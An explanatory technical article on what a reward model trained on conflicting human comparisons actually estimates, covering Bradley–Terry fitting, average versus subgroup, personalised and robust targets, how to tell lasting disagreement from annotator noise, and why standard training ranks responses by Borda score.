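# What a Reward Model Should Estimate When People's Preferences Conflict: Average, Subgroup, Personalised and Robust Utilities

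## What could a reward model trained on conflicting comparisons be meant to estimate?

A reward model is a function that gives a score to every response a language model might write to a prompt. Developers train it on comparisons, in each of which one person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. They then train the language model to write responses that get high scores. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) was an early landmark, and many later chat assistants were trained with some version of RLHF.

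The people who supply the comparisons often want different things. One reader likes a two-line answer and another wants every caveat, and people can disagree much more on political questions. The reward model still has to give each response a single number. That number could estimate how much the population values the response on average, or how much it is valued by one group, by one person, or by the group that likes it least. These quantities can favour different responses, and comparisons of the usual kind do not reveal all of them, however many a developer collects.

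### From comparisons to a trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives a typical comparison from PRISM, a dataset of conversations that 1,500 people in 75 countries had with 21 language models. One person asked who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The person preferred GPT-4's answer.

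To turn such choices into numbers, developers need an assumption about how choices relate to what people value. Let u(y) be a person's utility for response y, the number that stands for how much that person values it. The Bradley–Terry model then puts the probability that the person picks y over y′ at

σ(β(u(y) − u(y′))), with σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The logistic function σ turns any difference in utility into a probability between 0 and 1. The factor β is choice precision. At β = 0 the person is equally likely to pick either response, and at a large β they nearly always pick the one with the higher utility. With β = 1, the person picks the higher-utility response about 82% of the time when the utility gap is 1.5, and about 95% of the time when it is 3.

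Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace the model to Ernst Zermelo in 1929 and to Bradley and Terry in 1952, and sports ranking remains one of its main uses. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that it is less clear why the model should suit written responses. The paper defends this use partly on the grounds of order consistency, which means that a fitted model puts responses in the right order. For one person there is a right order, but when two people disagree, there isn't one until somebody specifies what the responses should be ranked by.

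Training replaces u with a reward model r, usually a pretrained language model whose output layer developers have swapped for one that produces a single number. For a prompt x, they choose the r that maximises the log-likelihood of the observed choices, which is the sum over all comparisons of

log σ(r(x, chosen response) − r(x, rejected response)).

This expression has no term for who made each comparison. Liu and colleagues explain that it assumes all annotators share one preference mechanism, so when two people choose differently, their choices are treated as noisy readings of the same utilities.

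Developers then treat the language model as a policy, that is, a probability distribution π over responses to each prompt, and adjust it to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − λ·KL(π ‖ π₀), where y comes from π.

Here π₀ is the model before this stage, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far π has moved away from it. Every reward model has errors, and a policy trained without the penalty, which has weight λ, drifts towards responses that score well only because of those errors. The best policy gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(y)·exp(r(x, y)/λ). This policy therefore depends on the sizes of the reward differences as well as the order of the rewards, and when λ is small, even a small difference shifts a lot of probability.

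*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, which rearranges this solution to replace the reward with λ·log(π(y)/π₀(y)) and then fits the policy directly to the comparisons. DPO does not resolve the problem of disagreement because, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes, it has no theory of whose preferences count.

### What comparisons fix about one person

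Suppose first that one person makes all the comparisons. The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on differences in utility, so adding 10 to all of that person's utilities leaves every choice probability unchanged. The comparisons therefore determine the utilities only up to an additive constant.

Even this much requires the comparisons to connect all the responses. In a graph with a dot for each response and a line between any two that the person has compared, there must be a path between every pair of dots. Fang and colleagues state that the choice probabilities then determine all the utilities, once a convention sets the constant (for instance, that the utilities sum to zero). If the person has compared a with b and c with d, but nothing across the two pairs, each pair has its own free constant, and the choice probabilities don't determine whether a is better than c. A reward model partly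 avoids this problem by scoring responses through shared features, so that what it learns from one pair carries over to others, but the result then depends on those features.

In RLHF, both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so each prompt has its own arbitrary constant. This constant doesn't affect the policy, which only divides probability among responses to the same prompt. But the constants matter when there are two people, because each person has their own and no comparison shows where one person's zero lies relative to the other's.

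Comparisons also don't determine the scale of utility, because choice precision (β) and utility appear only as a product. A person with a utility gap of 3 and β = 1 behaves exactly like a person with a gap of 1.5 and β = 2. The usual convention sets β to 1, which measures utility in units of choice noise.

### Four candidate targets

Now suppose there are many people, and let uᵢ(y) be the utility of person i. Many papers simplify by sorting people into types and giving each type one utility function. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026), for example, writes the Bradley–Terry model with a separate reward function for each type. There are four main candidates for the target, which is the quantity a developer wants the reward model to estimate.

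**Average utility** is E[uᵢ(y)], where i is a random member of the population. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, adopt this target and justify it with a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which supports adding up people's utilities. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, call the same quantity utilitarian welfare. Its value depends on which population is averaged over. Paid labellers are seldom a representative sample of the people who will use the model, so the two groups' averages can differ.

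**Subgroup utility** is E[uᵢ(y) | i belongs to g], the average utility within a group g. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) sets up two such groups using a dataset of film reviews. The majority wants positive sentiment and hardly cares about length, while the minority wants concise text and is indifferent to sentiment.

**Individual utility** is uᵢ(y) itself. A reward model with this target needs information about the person as an additional input, and its output for the same response varies from person to person.

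**A robust aggregate** summarises many people's utilities with extra weight on those who fare worst. The standard case is the minimum over groups,

min over g of E[uᵢ(y) | i belongs to g].

If the reward is the minimum utility across groups, a response scores well only if no group dislikes it much. Taking this minimum assumes that a utility of 1 means the same in every group, which the comparisons do not establish. Chakraborty and colleagues instead compute each group's expected reward under the whole policy and then take the minimum. A policy can then make up for a response that one group dislikes by sometimes producing one that the group likes.

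### A small example

In a hypothetical example, a prompt has three possible responses. Response a is brief, c is long and technical, and b lies in between. A 60% majority prefers brevity, while a 40% minority strongly prefers technical detail. Everyone within a group has the same utilities, and β is 1 for all.

| Response | Majority (60%) | Minority (40%) | Average | Minimum over groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
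| a | 3 | 0 | 1.8 | 0 |
| b | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| c | 0 | 5 | 2.0 | 0 |

The last two columns are simple arithmetic. For example, the average for a is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.8. Although most people rank c last, it has the highest average because the minority gains more from c than the majority gains from a. Response b has the highest minimum over groups. A developer who can personalise gives a to the majority and c to the minority. Standard training on the pooled comparisons ranks a first, so it matches neither the average nor the minimum. Each group in the example contains only one kind of person, so subgroup and individual utility are the same, which would rarely be true of real people.

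If the minority valued c at 4 instead of 5, the average for c would drop to 1.6 and a would come first. Yet members of the minority would pick c over a about 98.2% of the time if they valued it at 4 and 99.3% if they valued it at 5. Which response has the highest average utility can thus depend on how strongly people feel, and strength of feeling has little effect on choices that are already near-unanimous within a group.

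The KL penalty also keeps the policy from always writing the top response. Suppose the rewards equal the averages in the table and π₀ gives the three responses equal probability. At λ = 1, the trained policy writes c 41% of the time, a 34% and b 25%. At λ = 0.1, it writes c 88% of the time and a in most of the remaining cases.

Response b maximises the minimum utility only among single responses. A developer could also serve everyone the same lottery, a fixed probability distribution over responses. A suitable mixture of a and c gives both groups an expected utility above 1.5, so b is no longer best under the policy-level version of the minimum. In this example, protecting the worst-off group therefore doesn't require choosing the compromise response once lotteries are allowed.

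### Identifiability and sampling error

A target is identifiable from a given kind of data if the distribution of the data determines it uniquely. If two populations would produce the same distribution but differ on the target, a developer with unlimited data of that kind still could not tell which population is the real one. Fang and colleagues define identifiability this way for the utilities in a Bradley–Terry model, and the definition also applies to any quantity computed from people's utilities.

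Whether a reward model's target can be identified depends on both the target and the kind of data collected. Suppose there are two responses, y and z, and two populations. In the first, everyone values both responses at 1. In the second, half the people value y at 2 and z at 0, and the other half the reverse. If each person makes one comparison and their identity is not recorded, y wins half the time in both populations. The average utility of each response is also 1 in both, so for this pair we can know the average without knowing which population we have. But each response's minimum utility over the two halves is 1 in the first population and 0 in the second, and no number of such comparisons can show which minimum is correct. A second comparison from each person would help, because people with strong tastes would mostly repeat their choice and indifferent people would not.

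As Halpern and colleagues point out, an aggregated reward model cannot distinguish an even split from shared indifference. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) makes the related claim that such a model cannot distinguish an even split from full agreement. Taken literally, this is too strong, because full agreement produces a lopsided win rate and an even split produces 50%.

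Sampling error is a different problem, and more data fixes it. Suppose one member of the majority in the running example compares a with c ten times, with independent noise each time. The true gap of 3 is identifiable, because no other gap gives a long-run frequency of 95%. But the chance that a wins all ten comparisons is about 62%, and when that happens the maximum-likelihood estimate is infinite, because a larger gap always fits ten wins out of ten better. L. R. Ford proved in 1957 that, in general, a finite estimate exists only if, however one splits the responses into two sets, each set contains some response that has beaten a response in the other. After a thousand comparisons, the standard error in this example would be roughly 0.15.

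In practice, sampling error and an unidentifiable target look alike because both lead to poor reward estimates. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind reduces sampling error, but it does not help if the data cannot identify the target.

### One shared policy or many

The average and the robust aggregate give each response one number for the whole population, so they suit a developer who will serve one policy to everyone. Subgroup and individual utilities vary between groups or people, so they can be used to train many policies, or one policy that takes the user's identity as an input. They can also help in training a shared policy, since computing the minimum over groups requires the subgroup utilities.

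In the example, the best single response yields an average utility of 2.0, while personalisation yields 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.8. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons to use a shared policy despite this large gain. The developer may have no way to observe a user's type when the model is in use, and sometimes a broadly accepted standard of truth or safety should take precedence over individual taste. The PRISM comparison illustrates the second reason, since a developer would be unlikely to want to tell users that Zuma was still president, even if some preferred to hear it. For a shared policy, Shirali and colleagues favour the average, arguing that any other weighting would count people unequally and would need a strong justification.

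A portfolio is a middle option between one policy for everyone and one per user. It is a small set of policies that includes at least one that is nearly right for each user. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026) describes a user by the weights they put on several reward models, one for each quality of a response. Users often care about only a few of these qualities, and the reward models overlap, so a few policies can serve many users well. In one experiment with 19 reward models, a portfolio built for four carefully chosen ones was a good approximation for all 19.

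A reward model that estimates one kind of target well may estimate another badly. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) construct a case with two equally large groups, where one group chooses option A 80% of the time and the other 20%. A model that swaps these two figures matches the population's overall rate of 50% exactly but is badly wrong about both groups. They add that a system can predict each user's preferences well without representing the range of opinion in the population, so personalisation is a separate question.

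### Why the target comes before the method

Liu and colleagues treat the choice among these targets as an open question. They write that the central challenge for statistics, beyond fitting a richer model, is to decide whether to estimate an average, subgroup, personalised or robust utility, and to find out when sparse, noisy and conflicting comparisons identify each of them. They return to the question among the open problems at the end of the survey, with a slightly different list that includes Pareto-efficient compromises. A response is Pareto-efficient if no alternative is better for someone and worse for nobody. This is a sensible minimum requirement, but it often leaves several responses to choose from, as in the running example, where a, b and c all meet it.

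A better method cannot decide what the reward model should estimate. If a training run on the example puts a first, that result is wrong when the target is the average or the minimum, but right when the target is the utility of a member of the majority. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026), which proposes learning from how long people take to choose, notes that even full knowledge of every annotator's preferences would leave open how to combine them into one reward.

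A developer could train several models and keep the one that users like best, without choosing a target in advance, and this is probably close to what many companies do. But "the one that users like best" is also an aggregate. If it means the model that wins the most head-to-head votes, each vote counts the same however much the voter cares, and the minority in the example will lose c without anyone having decided that it should.

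The choice also affects what data to collect. For an average over the population, the developer needs a sample that resembles the population. For subgroup utilities, it helps to record group membership, and for individual utilities, each person has to supply several comparisons under one identifier. A developer who has kept only anonymous comparisons generally cannot work out later which ones came from the same person or group.

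## How can lasting disagreement be told from noise?

An even split in anonymous choices can come from near-indifference or from two groups with firmly opposed preferences, as the earlier example with responses y and z showed. It can also come from people who had no preference and picked a response only because the form required a choice.

A developer should react differently in each case. If everyone is close to indifferent, all the targets give the two responses nearly equal scores, and it hardly matters which one the policy writes. If there are two camps, the scores depend on the target. If people had no preference, there may be no difference in utility to estimate. It may then be better to rewrite the question or have the model ask the user what they meant.

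### What anonymous forced choices leave open

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out exactly how much anonymous comparisons reveal about this. They assume that each annotator has a fixed type. Faced with a given pair, a person of that type prefers the first response with some probability, prefers the second with some probability, and otherwise has no strict preference, which covers ties, refusals and "I can't compare these". Let m be the probability of preferring the first minus the probability of preferring the second, and let n be the probability of having no strict preference. Three quantities then describe the population's view of the pair:

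- aggregate direction, μ = E[m], which runs from −1 (everyone always prefers the second response) to 1 (everyone always prefers the first);
- persistent disagreement, τ = Var(m), which measures how much people's tendencies differ from each other;
- non-binary mass, α = E[n], the average probability of having no strict preference.

One person's wavering doesn't add to τ. If everyone chooses as if by tossing a fair coin, m is 0 for each person, so τ is 0.

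When the form forces a choice, Saravanan and colleagues assume that a person without a preference picks either response with probability ½. The first response then wins a share (1 + μ)/2 of the comparisons, whatever τ and α are. Unlimited anonymous choices therefore determine μ, but they reveal nothing about the other two beyond the limits

α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ².

Someone who has no preference a share n of the time can't lean either way by more than 1 − n, so |m| ≤ 1 − n. Both limits follow from this. Averaging over people gives the first. The second follows because τ = E[m²] − μ², and m² is never larger than |m|, so E[m²] is at most 1 − α. Every combination within these limits is possible. Identical people give τ = 0, firm supporters of each response plus people with no preference give the upper limit, and mixtures of the two populations give everything in between.

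At μ = 0, all three explanations of the even split fit. The rates in the table follow from the definitions.

| Population | τ | α | Two people disagree | One person changes their answer | People decline to choose, if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone nearly indifferent | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two firm camps | 1 | 0 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 0 | 1 | 50% | 50% | 100% |

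In the running example, a beats c in 57.4% of comparisons, so μ is about 0.15. The two groups hold firm views, so τ is about 0.86, and α is 0. But the anonymous choices would look the same if τ were anywhere from 0 to 0.98, or if 85% of people had no preference. Saravanan and colleagues add that if two populations produce the same anonymous choices, any test to distinguish them must be wrong at least half the time in one of them. So if personalisation suits one population and averaging out noise suits the other, a better estimator won't help to choose between the two methods.

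### Asking twice and letting people decline

A developer can learn τ by asking some annotators the same question twice. Code a choice of the first response as +1 and a choice of the second as −1. If two different people answer, the product of their answers averages μ². If one person answers twice, the product averages E[m²], which is μ² + τ. Since two such answers differ with probability (1 − average product)/2, it follows that

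(rate at which two people disagree) − (rate at which one person changes their answer) = τ/2.

For example, if two people disagree 50% of the time and a person changes their own answer 20% of the time, the gap is 0.3 and τ is 0.6.

Repeated questions don't reveal α because, as the table shows, near-indifferent people change their answers as often as people with no preference. Adding a "no preference" button gives α as the share of people who press it. The difference between the shares who choose each response then gives μ. One answer per person is not enough to estimate τ, even with the button, so a developer who wants all three quantities needs both the button and repeated questions.

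Both designs rest on assumptions that real annotators may break. The identity treats a person's two answers as independent, given their type. Someone who remembers their first answer and repeats it inflates the estimate of τ. People without a preference may also fall back on a habit, such as picking the longer response, instead of choosing at random. That shifts μ, and if only some people have the habit, its effect is counted as lasting disagreement. Saravanan and colleagues also warn that a high τ can come from stable differences in how people read the task, so it doesn't prove that they hold different values.

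τ also does not measure how much people care. Lowering the minority's utility for c from 5 to 4 puts a ahead on average, but τ for that pair falls only from 0.86 to 0.84. Recovering the average requires more information.

The guarantees are also expensive. Suppose a developer wants to sort pairs by whether τ and α lie above chosen thresholds, the true values are at least Γ away from those thresholds, and the chance of any mistake across Q pairs should be at most δ. Saravanan and colleagues prove that for each pair it is enough to collect

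- (32/Γ²)·log(6Q/δ) repeated answers from the same annotator,
- (128/Γ²)·log(6Q/δ) anonymous choices, and
- (2/Γ²)·log(6Q/δ) answers with the option to decline.

For a single pair, with Γ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 15,300 repeats, 61,300 anonymous choices and 960 answers with the option. These are worst-case bounds, and a rough estimate needs far less data. If μ is known to be 0 and τ is 0.6, a hundred repeats give a standard error of about 0.08. The identity also holds on average over many pairs, so a few repeats on each of a thousand pairs would be enough to estimate the typical amount of lasting disagreement, but not to identify which pairs have it.

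So far the method has been tested only on synthetic data. Saravanan and colleagues simulated pairs with low τ and α, pairs with high τ, and pairs with high α, using the same values of μ in all three sets. A rule based on anonymous choices did little better than chance at telling the sets apart. Adding repeats identified the high-τ pairs, adding an option to decline identified the high-α pairs, and only the two together recovered all three sets. Because the simulated data came from the constructions in the proofs, these results check the mathematics but provide little evidence about annotators.

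### Why annotators disagree

The best-known evidence on real disagreement comes from *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which examined two datasets that kept each annotator's label: MultiPref, with 10,000 pairs and four annotators per pair, and HelpSteer2, with 12,000 pairs and three to five annotators per pair. Annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, leaving out cases with only ties or slight preferences.

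Zhang and colleagues then read samples of these pairs and recorded likely causes, often several for one pair. Verbosity was the most common, at 38% in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Format was recorded for 20% and 32% of the sampled pairs, respectively, and ambiguous prompts for 20% and 22%. Errors in the responses, which annotators can miss or weigh differently, appeared in 14% and 24%. They conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste, and that treating it as noise is a mistake.

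This is good evidence that the disagreements have intelligible causes, but weaker evidence that they last. A researcher can see that one response is seven times as long as the other without knowing whether the annotator who preferred it would prefer it again next week. The coding also depends on judgment. When three of the researchers labelled the same examples, their agreement was just under 0.6 on Cohen's κ, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Where an ambiguous prompt caused the split, people may have wanted the same thing but guessed differently at what the user meant.

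Zhang and colleagues also found that standard reward models gave similar reward gaps for divisive pairs and for pairs where annotators agreed. A model they trained to predict a distribution of rewards was better at identifying divisive pairs. If each annotator judges a pair only once, though, a wide distribution could still come from annotators who firmly disagree with each other or from annotators who waver.

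In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. The paper treats this figure as a practical ceiling on a model's accuracy and attributes most of the remaining error to ambiguous samples. But a disagreement rate of 28.6% is compatible with an average τ anywhere from 0 to 0.57, depending on how often each expert would change their own answer. If the disagreement is lasting, a model that is told which expert is judging could exceed 71.4%. A model without that information could too. If experts split 83 to 17 on every pair, two of them would agree about 72% of the time, but a model that always predicted the majority choice would be right 83% of the time.

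### How often people repeat their own choice

Repeat judgments of chatbot responses are scarce. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked ten people to judge the same response pairs again after three days, with their earlier answers hidden. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 cases (68%). The rate was 74% when they had first called a response much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. The sample is tiny. A change to "about the same" also counted as a failure to repeat, so the remaining 32% are not all reversals. Each person judged answers to their own queries, so there is no rate of disagreement between people to compare with the 32%, and τ can't be calculated.

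The same study gives a rough idea of α. Participants could answer "about the same", and they did so in 148 of the 821 retained judgments (18%), even though the researchers had picked pairs that differed substantially. A forced-choice form would have turned those 148 answers into apparent preferences.

A larger study, *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), measured consistency within one session. The researchers invited 530 PRISM participants back after two years to talk with four models at a time. The model a participant rated highest was also the one they ranked first in 68.8% of trials, compared with 25% expected by chance. Yet when shown their own descriptions from 2023 of how an AI should behave, 92% of participants agreed that these still held. People can evidently be much steadier about what they want in general than about which of several conversations provides it.

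A dataset with both rates has to come from outside language-model research. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) asked people which of two patients should get a kidney and repeated some of the questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In one controversial case, answers split 52.9% to 47.1%, so two people would disagree about half the time. The average participant gave their own more common answer 86.4% of the time, with a standard deviation of 14.4 points across the 52 participants. Given that mean and standard deviation, two answers from the same person would differ about 20% of the time, which puts τ at about 0.6, as in the worked example above. Most of the disagreement was lasting, but participants also wavered a good deal, especially those who found the choice close. On uncontroversial cases, people repeated their answer at least 99%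 of the time.

### Whether annotations measure preferences at all

Some researchers doubt that a wavering annotator has a preference to measure. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should settle this before they ask how to combine annotations. They draw on survey research, including Philip Converse's 1964 finding that people asked about the same political issues at different times often gave almost unrelated answers. They distinguish genuine preferences from "non-attitudes" (where the person has no view but answers anyway), preferences that people construct on the spot, and artifacts such as misreading the task.

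Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 cases in PRISM where one annotator had rated nearly identical material twice, and in 20% of these the two ratings were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Of 44 inconsistent ratings of identical exchanges, the researchers classified 57% as non-attitudes and 32% as constructed preferences. They chose these 44 for their inconsistency, so the percentages don't describe ratings in general. A person's rating can also shift without changing which of two responses they would choose.

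In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 annotators compare pairs of responses and then explain their choices. On some trials, the explanation page showed the response they had rejected as the one they had picked. They failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps, which Wu takes as evidence that people construct preferences while answering. However, the 91% figure doesn't measure how often choices are unstable, because participants saw only one response on that page and never chose again. Some also gave reasons that fitted their original choice.

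The argument is stronger against treating every label as equally informative than against preference data as a whole. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks one response in 75% of contexts (m = 0.5 in the notation above) has a weak preference worth learning. Their objection is stronger when answers depend on the wording or the order of presentation. Repeating a question in identical form would reproduce such an effect and make it look like a lasting preference, so repeats should vary the presentation, as Boerstler and colleagues did with the order of the patients and their features.

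### What unstable answers do to each target

For the average utility, people with no preference do limited harm if they choose at random. If half the annotators in the running example tossed a coin between a and c, a's win rate would fall from 57.4% to 53.7%. a would still rank above c, but the reward gap fitted to this pair alone would halve, from 0.30 to 0.15. Part of this shrinkage is appropriate, since someone who doesn't care adds nothing to the average difference in utility. Mistakes by people who do care also shrink the gap, and this error is easy to miss. When Wu swapped labels at random, swapping about 16% halved the reward gaps of a small model and swapping 33% halved those of a larger one, but swapping 10% lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point. The trained policy depends on the sizes of the gaps, so unnoticed noise changes what it writes.

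Subgroup utilities shrink in the same way, so a group whose members guess more often will seem to care less. Guessing is one way annotators differ in precision, and these differences matter once a developer compares groups.

Individual utility is the target most vulnerable to noise, because a personal reward model has few comparisons to learn from. If the person would have answered half of them differently on another day, the model will mistake chance answers for lasting preferences. Kirk and colleagues found that participants rated the opening response from a model tuned to their own past ratings as the best in 31.8% of trials, against 28.5% for the response from a model tuned on everyone's pooled ratings. The gain could be this small because little of the disagreement was lasting, or because the personalisation method was weak.

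Noise can make a group look worse off than it is, and a robust aggregate that takes the minimum over several noisy estimates tends to be too low. But discarding disagreement as noise may remove the minority that the aggregate is supposed to protect. Using PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues show that dropping the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The less consistent half had rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average. Perhaps their ratings were careless, but an annotator who gives nearly everything the top score will also look very consistent. Before dropping anyone, a developer could check whether the more lenient annotators give the same verdicts when asked again.

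## What does a single reward model recover when people disagree?

Suppose that annotators' answers are stable and follow the Bradley–Terry formula, and that a developer can collect unlimited anonymous comparisons. Standard training still combines people's utilities by a rule that nobody chose. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) found in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the reward model ranks responses by their Borda score, which is the probability that a randomly drawn person would choose a response over a randomly drawn alternative.

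The name comes from Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed an equivalent way of counting votes in the 18th century. Each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate earns one point for every rival ranked below them.

### Deriving the result

Take a single prompt. Let D(y) be response y's share of the responses that the developer draws for comparison, and assume that the two responses in a pair come from D independently. Let p(y, z) be the share of people's choices between y and z that go to y. A response counts as tying with itself, so p(y, y) = ½. The Borda score is then

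B(y) = Σ_z D(z)·p(y, z).

With unlimited data, each pair contributes this much to the negative log-likelihood that training minimises:

−p(y, z)·log σ(r(y) − r(z)) − p(z, y)·log σ(r(z) − r(y)).

If we raise r(y) slightly, this term changes at the rate σ(r(y) − r(z)) − p(y, z), which is y's predicted win rate against z minus its actual one. The same holds for every pair that contains y, and at the best fit these effects cancel out:

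Σ_z D(z)·σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ_z D(z)·p(y, z) = B(y).

The fitted model may therefore get individual pairs wrong, but it matches each response's overall win rate. Let f(t) = Σ_z D(z)·σ(t − r(z)), so that the left-hand side of the equation is f(r(y)). The function f is the same for every response and increases with t because σ does, so one response has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

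The argument requires a finite best fit and a reward that training can set freely for each response. Real reward models share parameters across responses, and restricting the reward to a linear function of fixed features can make its ranking differ from the Borda ranking. The result covers only the order of the rewards, not the sizes of the gaps between them.

The matching of win rates is much older than RLHF. Halpern and colleagues, whose short proof the derivation above follows, trace it to Zermelo's 1929 paper. Zermelo and several later writers assumed that a Bradley–Terry model had generated the comparison results. A 2009 paper by Lowell Bruce Anderson and colleagues came closest to the modern statement. Siththaranjan and colleagues brought the result to RLHF as part of a more general point about "hidden context". Hidden context is anything that affects a choice but is not an input to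 the reward model, such as the annotator's identity or the instructions they were following.

DPO fits the same likelihood with λ·log(π(y)/π₀(y)) in place of r(y), so the same equation applies. Shirali and colleagues proved that the ratio π(y)/π₀(y) therefore ranks responses by Borda score. The ratio measures how much training changes each response's probability, so a response with a low Borda score can still be the most likely one if π₀ strongly favoured it.

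### What training does with the running example

In the running example, suppose the developer draws a, b and c equally often. The win rates follow from the utilities in the first table. The fitted rewards solve the matching condition above, shifted to sum to zero. The Borda scores leave out each response's tie with itself, which doesn't affect their order.

| Response | Beats a | Beats b | Beats c | Borda score | Fitted reward | Average utility |
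|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 56.4% | 57.4% | 0.57 | 0.185 | 1.8 |
| b | 43.6% | – | 50.2% | 0.47 | −0.082 | 1.5 |
| c | 42.6% | 49.8% | – | 0.46 | −0.103 | 2.0 |

The trained reward model ranks a first and c last. With λ = 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, a policy trained on these rewards writes a in 89% of cases, about as often as the policy trained on the average utilities writes c.

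The cause is the shape of the logistic curve, which flattens as utility gaps grow. Between a and c, the majority's utility gap of 3 moves each member's probability of choosing their preferred option 0.453 above one half, and the minority's gap of 5 moves it 0.493 above. The second gap is 67% larger than the first but shifts the probability only 9% more, so the majority prevails. However much the minority valued c, its Borda score would stay below 0.47 and a would still come first.

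Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the strength of people's preferences also has no effect when they choose without noise, because each person then adds to a response's Borda score only the share of alternatives they like less than that response. They illustrate the danger with a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The few who need the grant lose a great deal when the chatbot stops mentioning it, but their comparisons count no more than anyone else's.

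The compression also has the benefit of limiting each person's influence. This guards against serving the people with the most extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues note could be dangerous. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring compromise responses to which no group strongly objects, but it does not always choose them. In the running example, the compromise is b, yet a wins despite the minority's strong objection. Shirali and colleagues give a starker case, in which 90% of people slightly prefer a response that the other 10% find offensive, and the offensive response wins.

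Some developers compress the data further by replacing the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before training. Halpern and colleagues point out that this turns the rule into Copeland's, which ranks responses by how many head-to-head contests they win. With enough annotators per pair, the near-tie between b and c in the example would become a win for b that counts as much as each of a's clearer wins over both.

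### The closest Bradley–Terry model

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, describe the same fit from another angle. They start from the choice probabilities in the data and make no assumption that any utilities lie behind them. Up to a constant and a scaling factor, they show, the training loss equals the average over compared pairs of

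KL(actual choice probabilities ‖ fitted choice probabilities).

This is the same divergence used in the policy's penalty, applied to the two outcomes of one comparison. Training thus projects the data onto the Bradley–Terry family, which means it finds the pattern of choices closest to the actual one among all those that some reward could produce. Pairs that annotators compare more often carry more weight.

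A single reward model can fit people's choices perfectly only if the odds of choosing y over z have the form h(y)/h(z) for some positive function h, which means the log-odds must add up along any chain of comparisons. In the running example, the log-odds are 0.255 for a over b and 0.009 for b over c, which add up to 0.264, but the log-odds for a over c are 0.299. No reward can match all three, and training produces a gap of about 0.29 between the rewards of a and c. Such misfits are normal when people differ, because a mixture of Bradley–Terry choosers does not generally behave like a single one.

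Pukdee and colleagues also identify a way of collecting data that guarantees a perfect fit. If a developer draws each winning response from one source and, independently, each losing response from another, the fitted reward for any response is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the two sources assign to it. Synthetic comparisons between a "good" and a "bad" generator can meet this condition, but a perfect fit isn't guaranteed for data from annotators who disagree.

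A good fit is also poor evidence that the reward model has found the average. The fitted model in the example ranks the response with the highest average utility last, yet it misses each win rate by only 0.3 percentage points. A developer would need about 30,000 comparisons of a pair to reduce the standard error of its win rate to that size. With only two responses, the model always fits the win rate perfectly, but it can still rank them in the reverse order of their average utilities.

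The weighting by pairs also shows why the Borda result requires the two responses to be drawn independently from D. Suppose the developer compares a with b and b with c equally often, but never compares a with c. Then c wins 49.8% of its comparisons and b only 46.9%, because half of b's comparisons are against the stronger response a. The fitted model still ranks b above c because it accounts for the strength of their opponents. When developers choose pairs selectively, for instance by always comparing a new model's response with an old one's, raw win rates may not match the order of the rewards.

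### Dependence on the sampled alternatives

A response's average utility has nothing to do with which other responses the developer happened to sample, whereas its Borda score does. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of people and three responses:

| Response | First type | Second type | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| y₂ | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| y₃ | 4 | 4 | 4 |

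Suppose y₁ and y₂ have equal shares of the sample. When y₃'s share rises from 2% to 4%, the response DPO ranks higher switches from y₂ to y₁, with the change at about 3.7%. No one's utilities have changed, and the switch occurs even with unlimited data. y₂ beats y₁ 50.2% of the time, but y₁ beats y₃ 57.5% of the time, compared with 52.0% for y₂, so each extra y₃ in the sample helps y₁ more.

Changing how alternatives are sampled cannot reverse the order of two responses if one does at least as well as the other against every possible opponent. In the running example, a has a higher win rate than c against each of the three responses, counting ties. Response a would therefore remain first however the developer sampled the alternatives, so choosing them more carefully would not recover the average.

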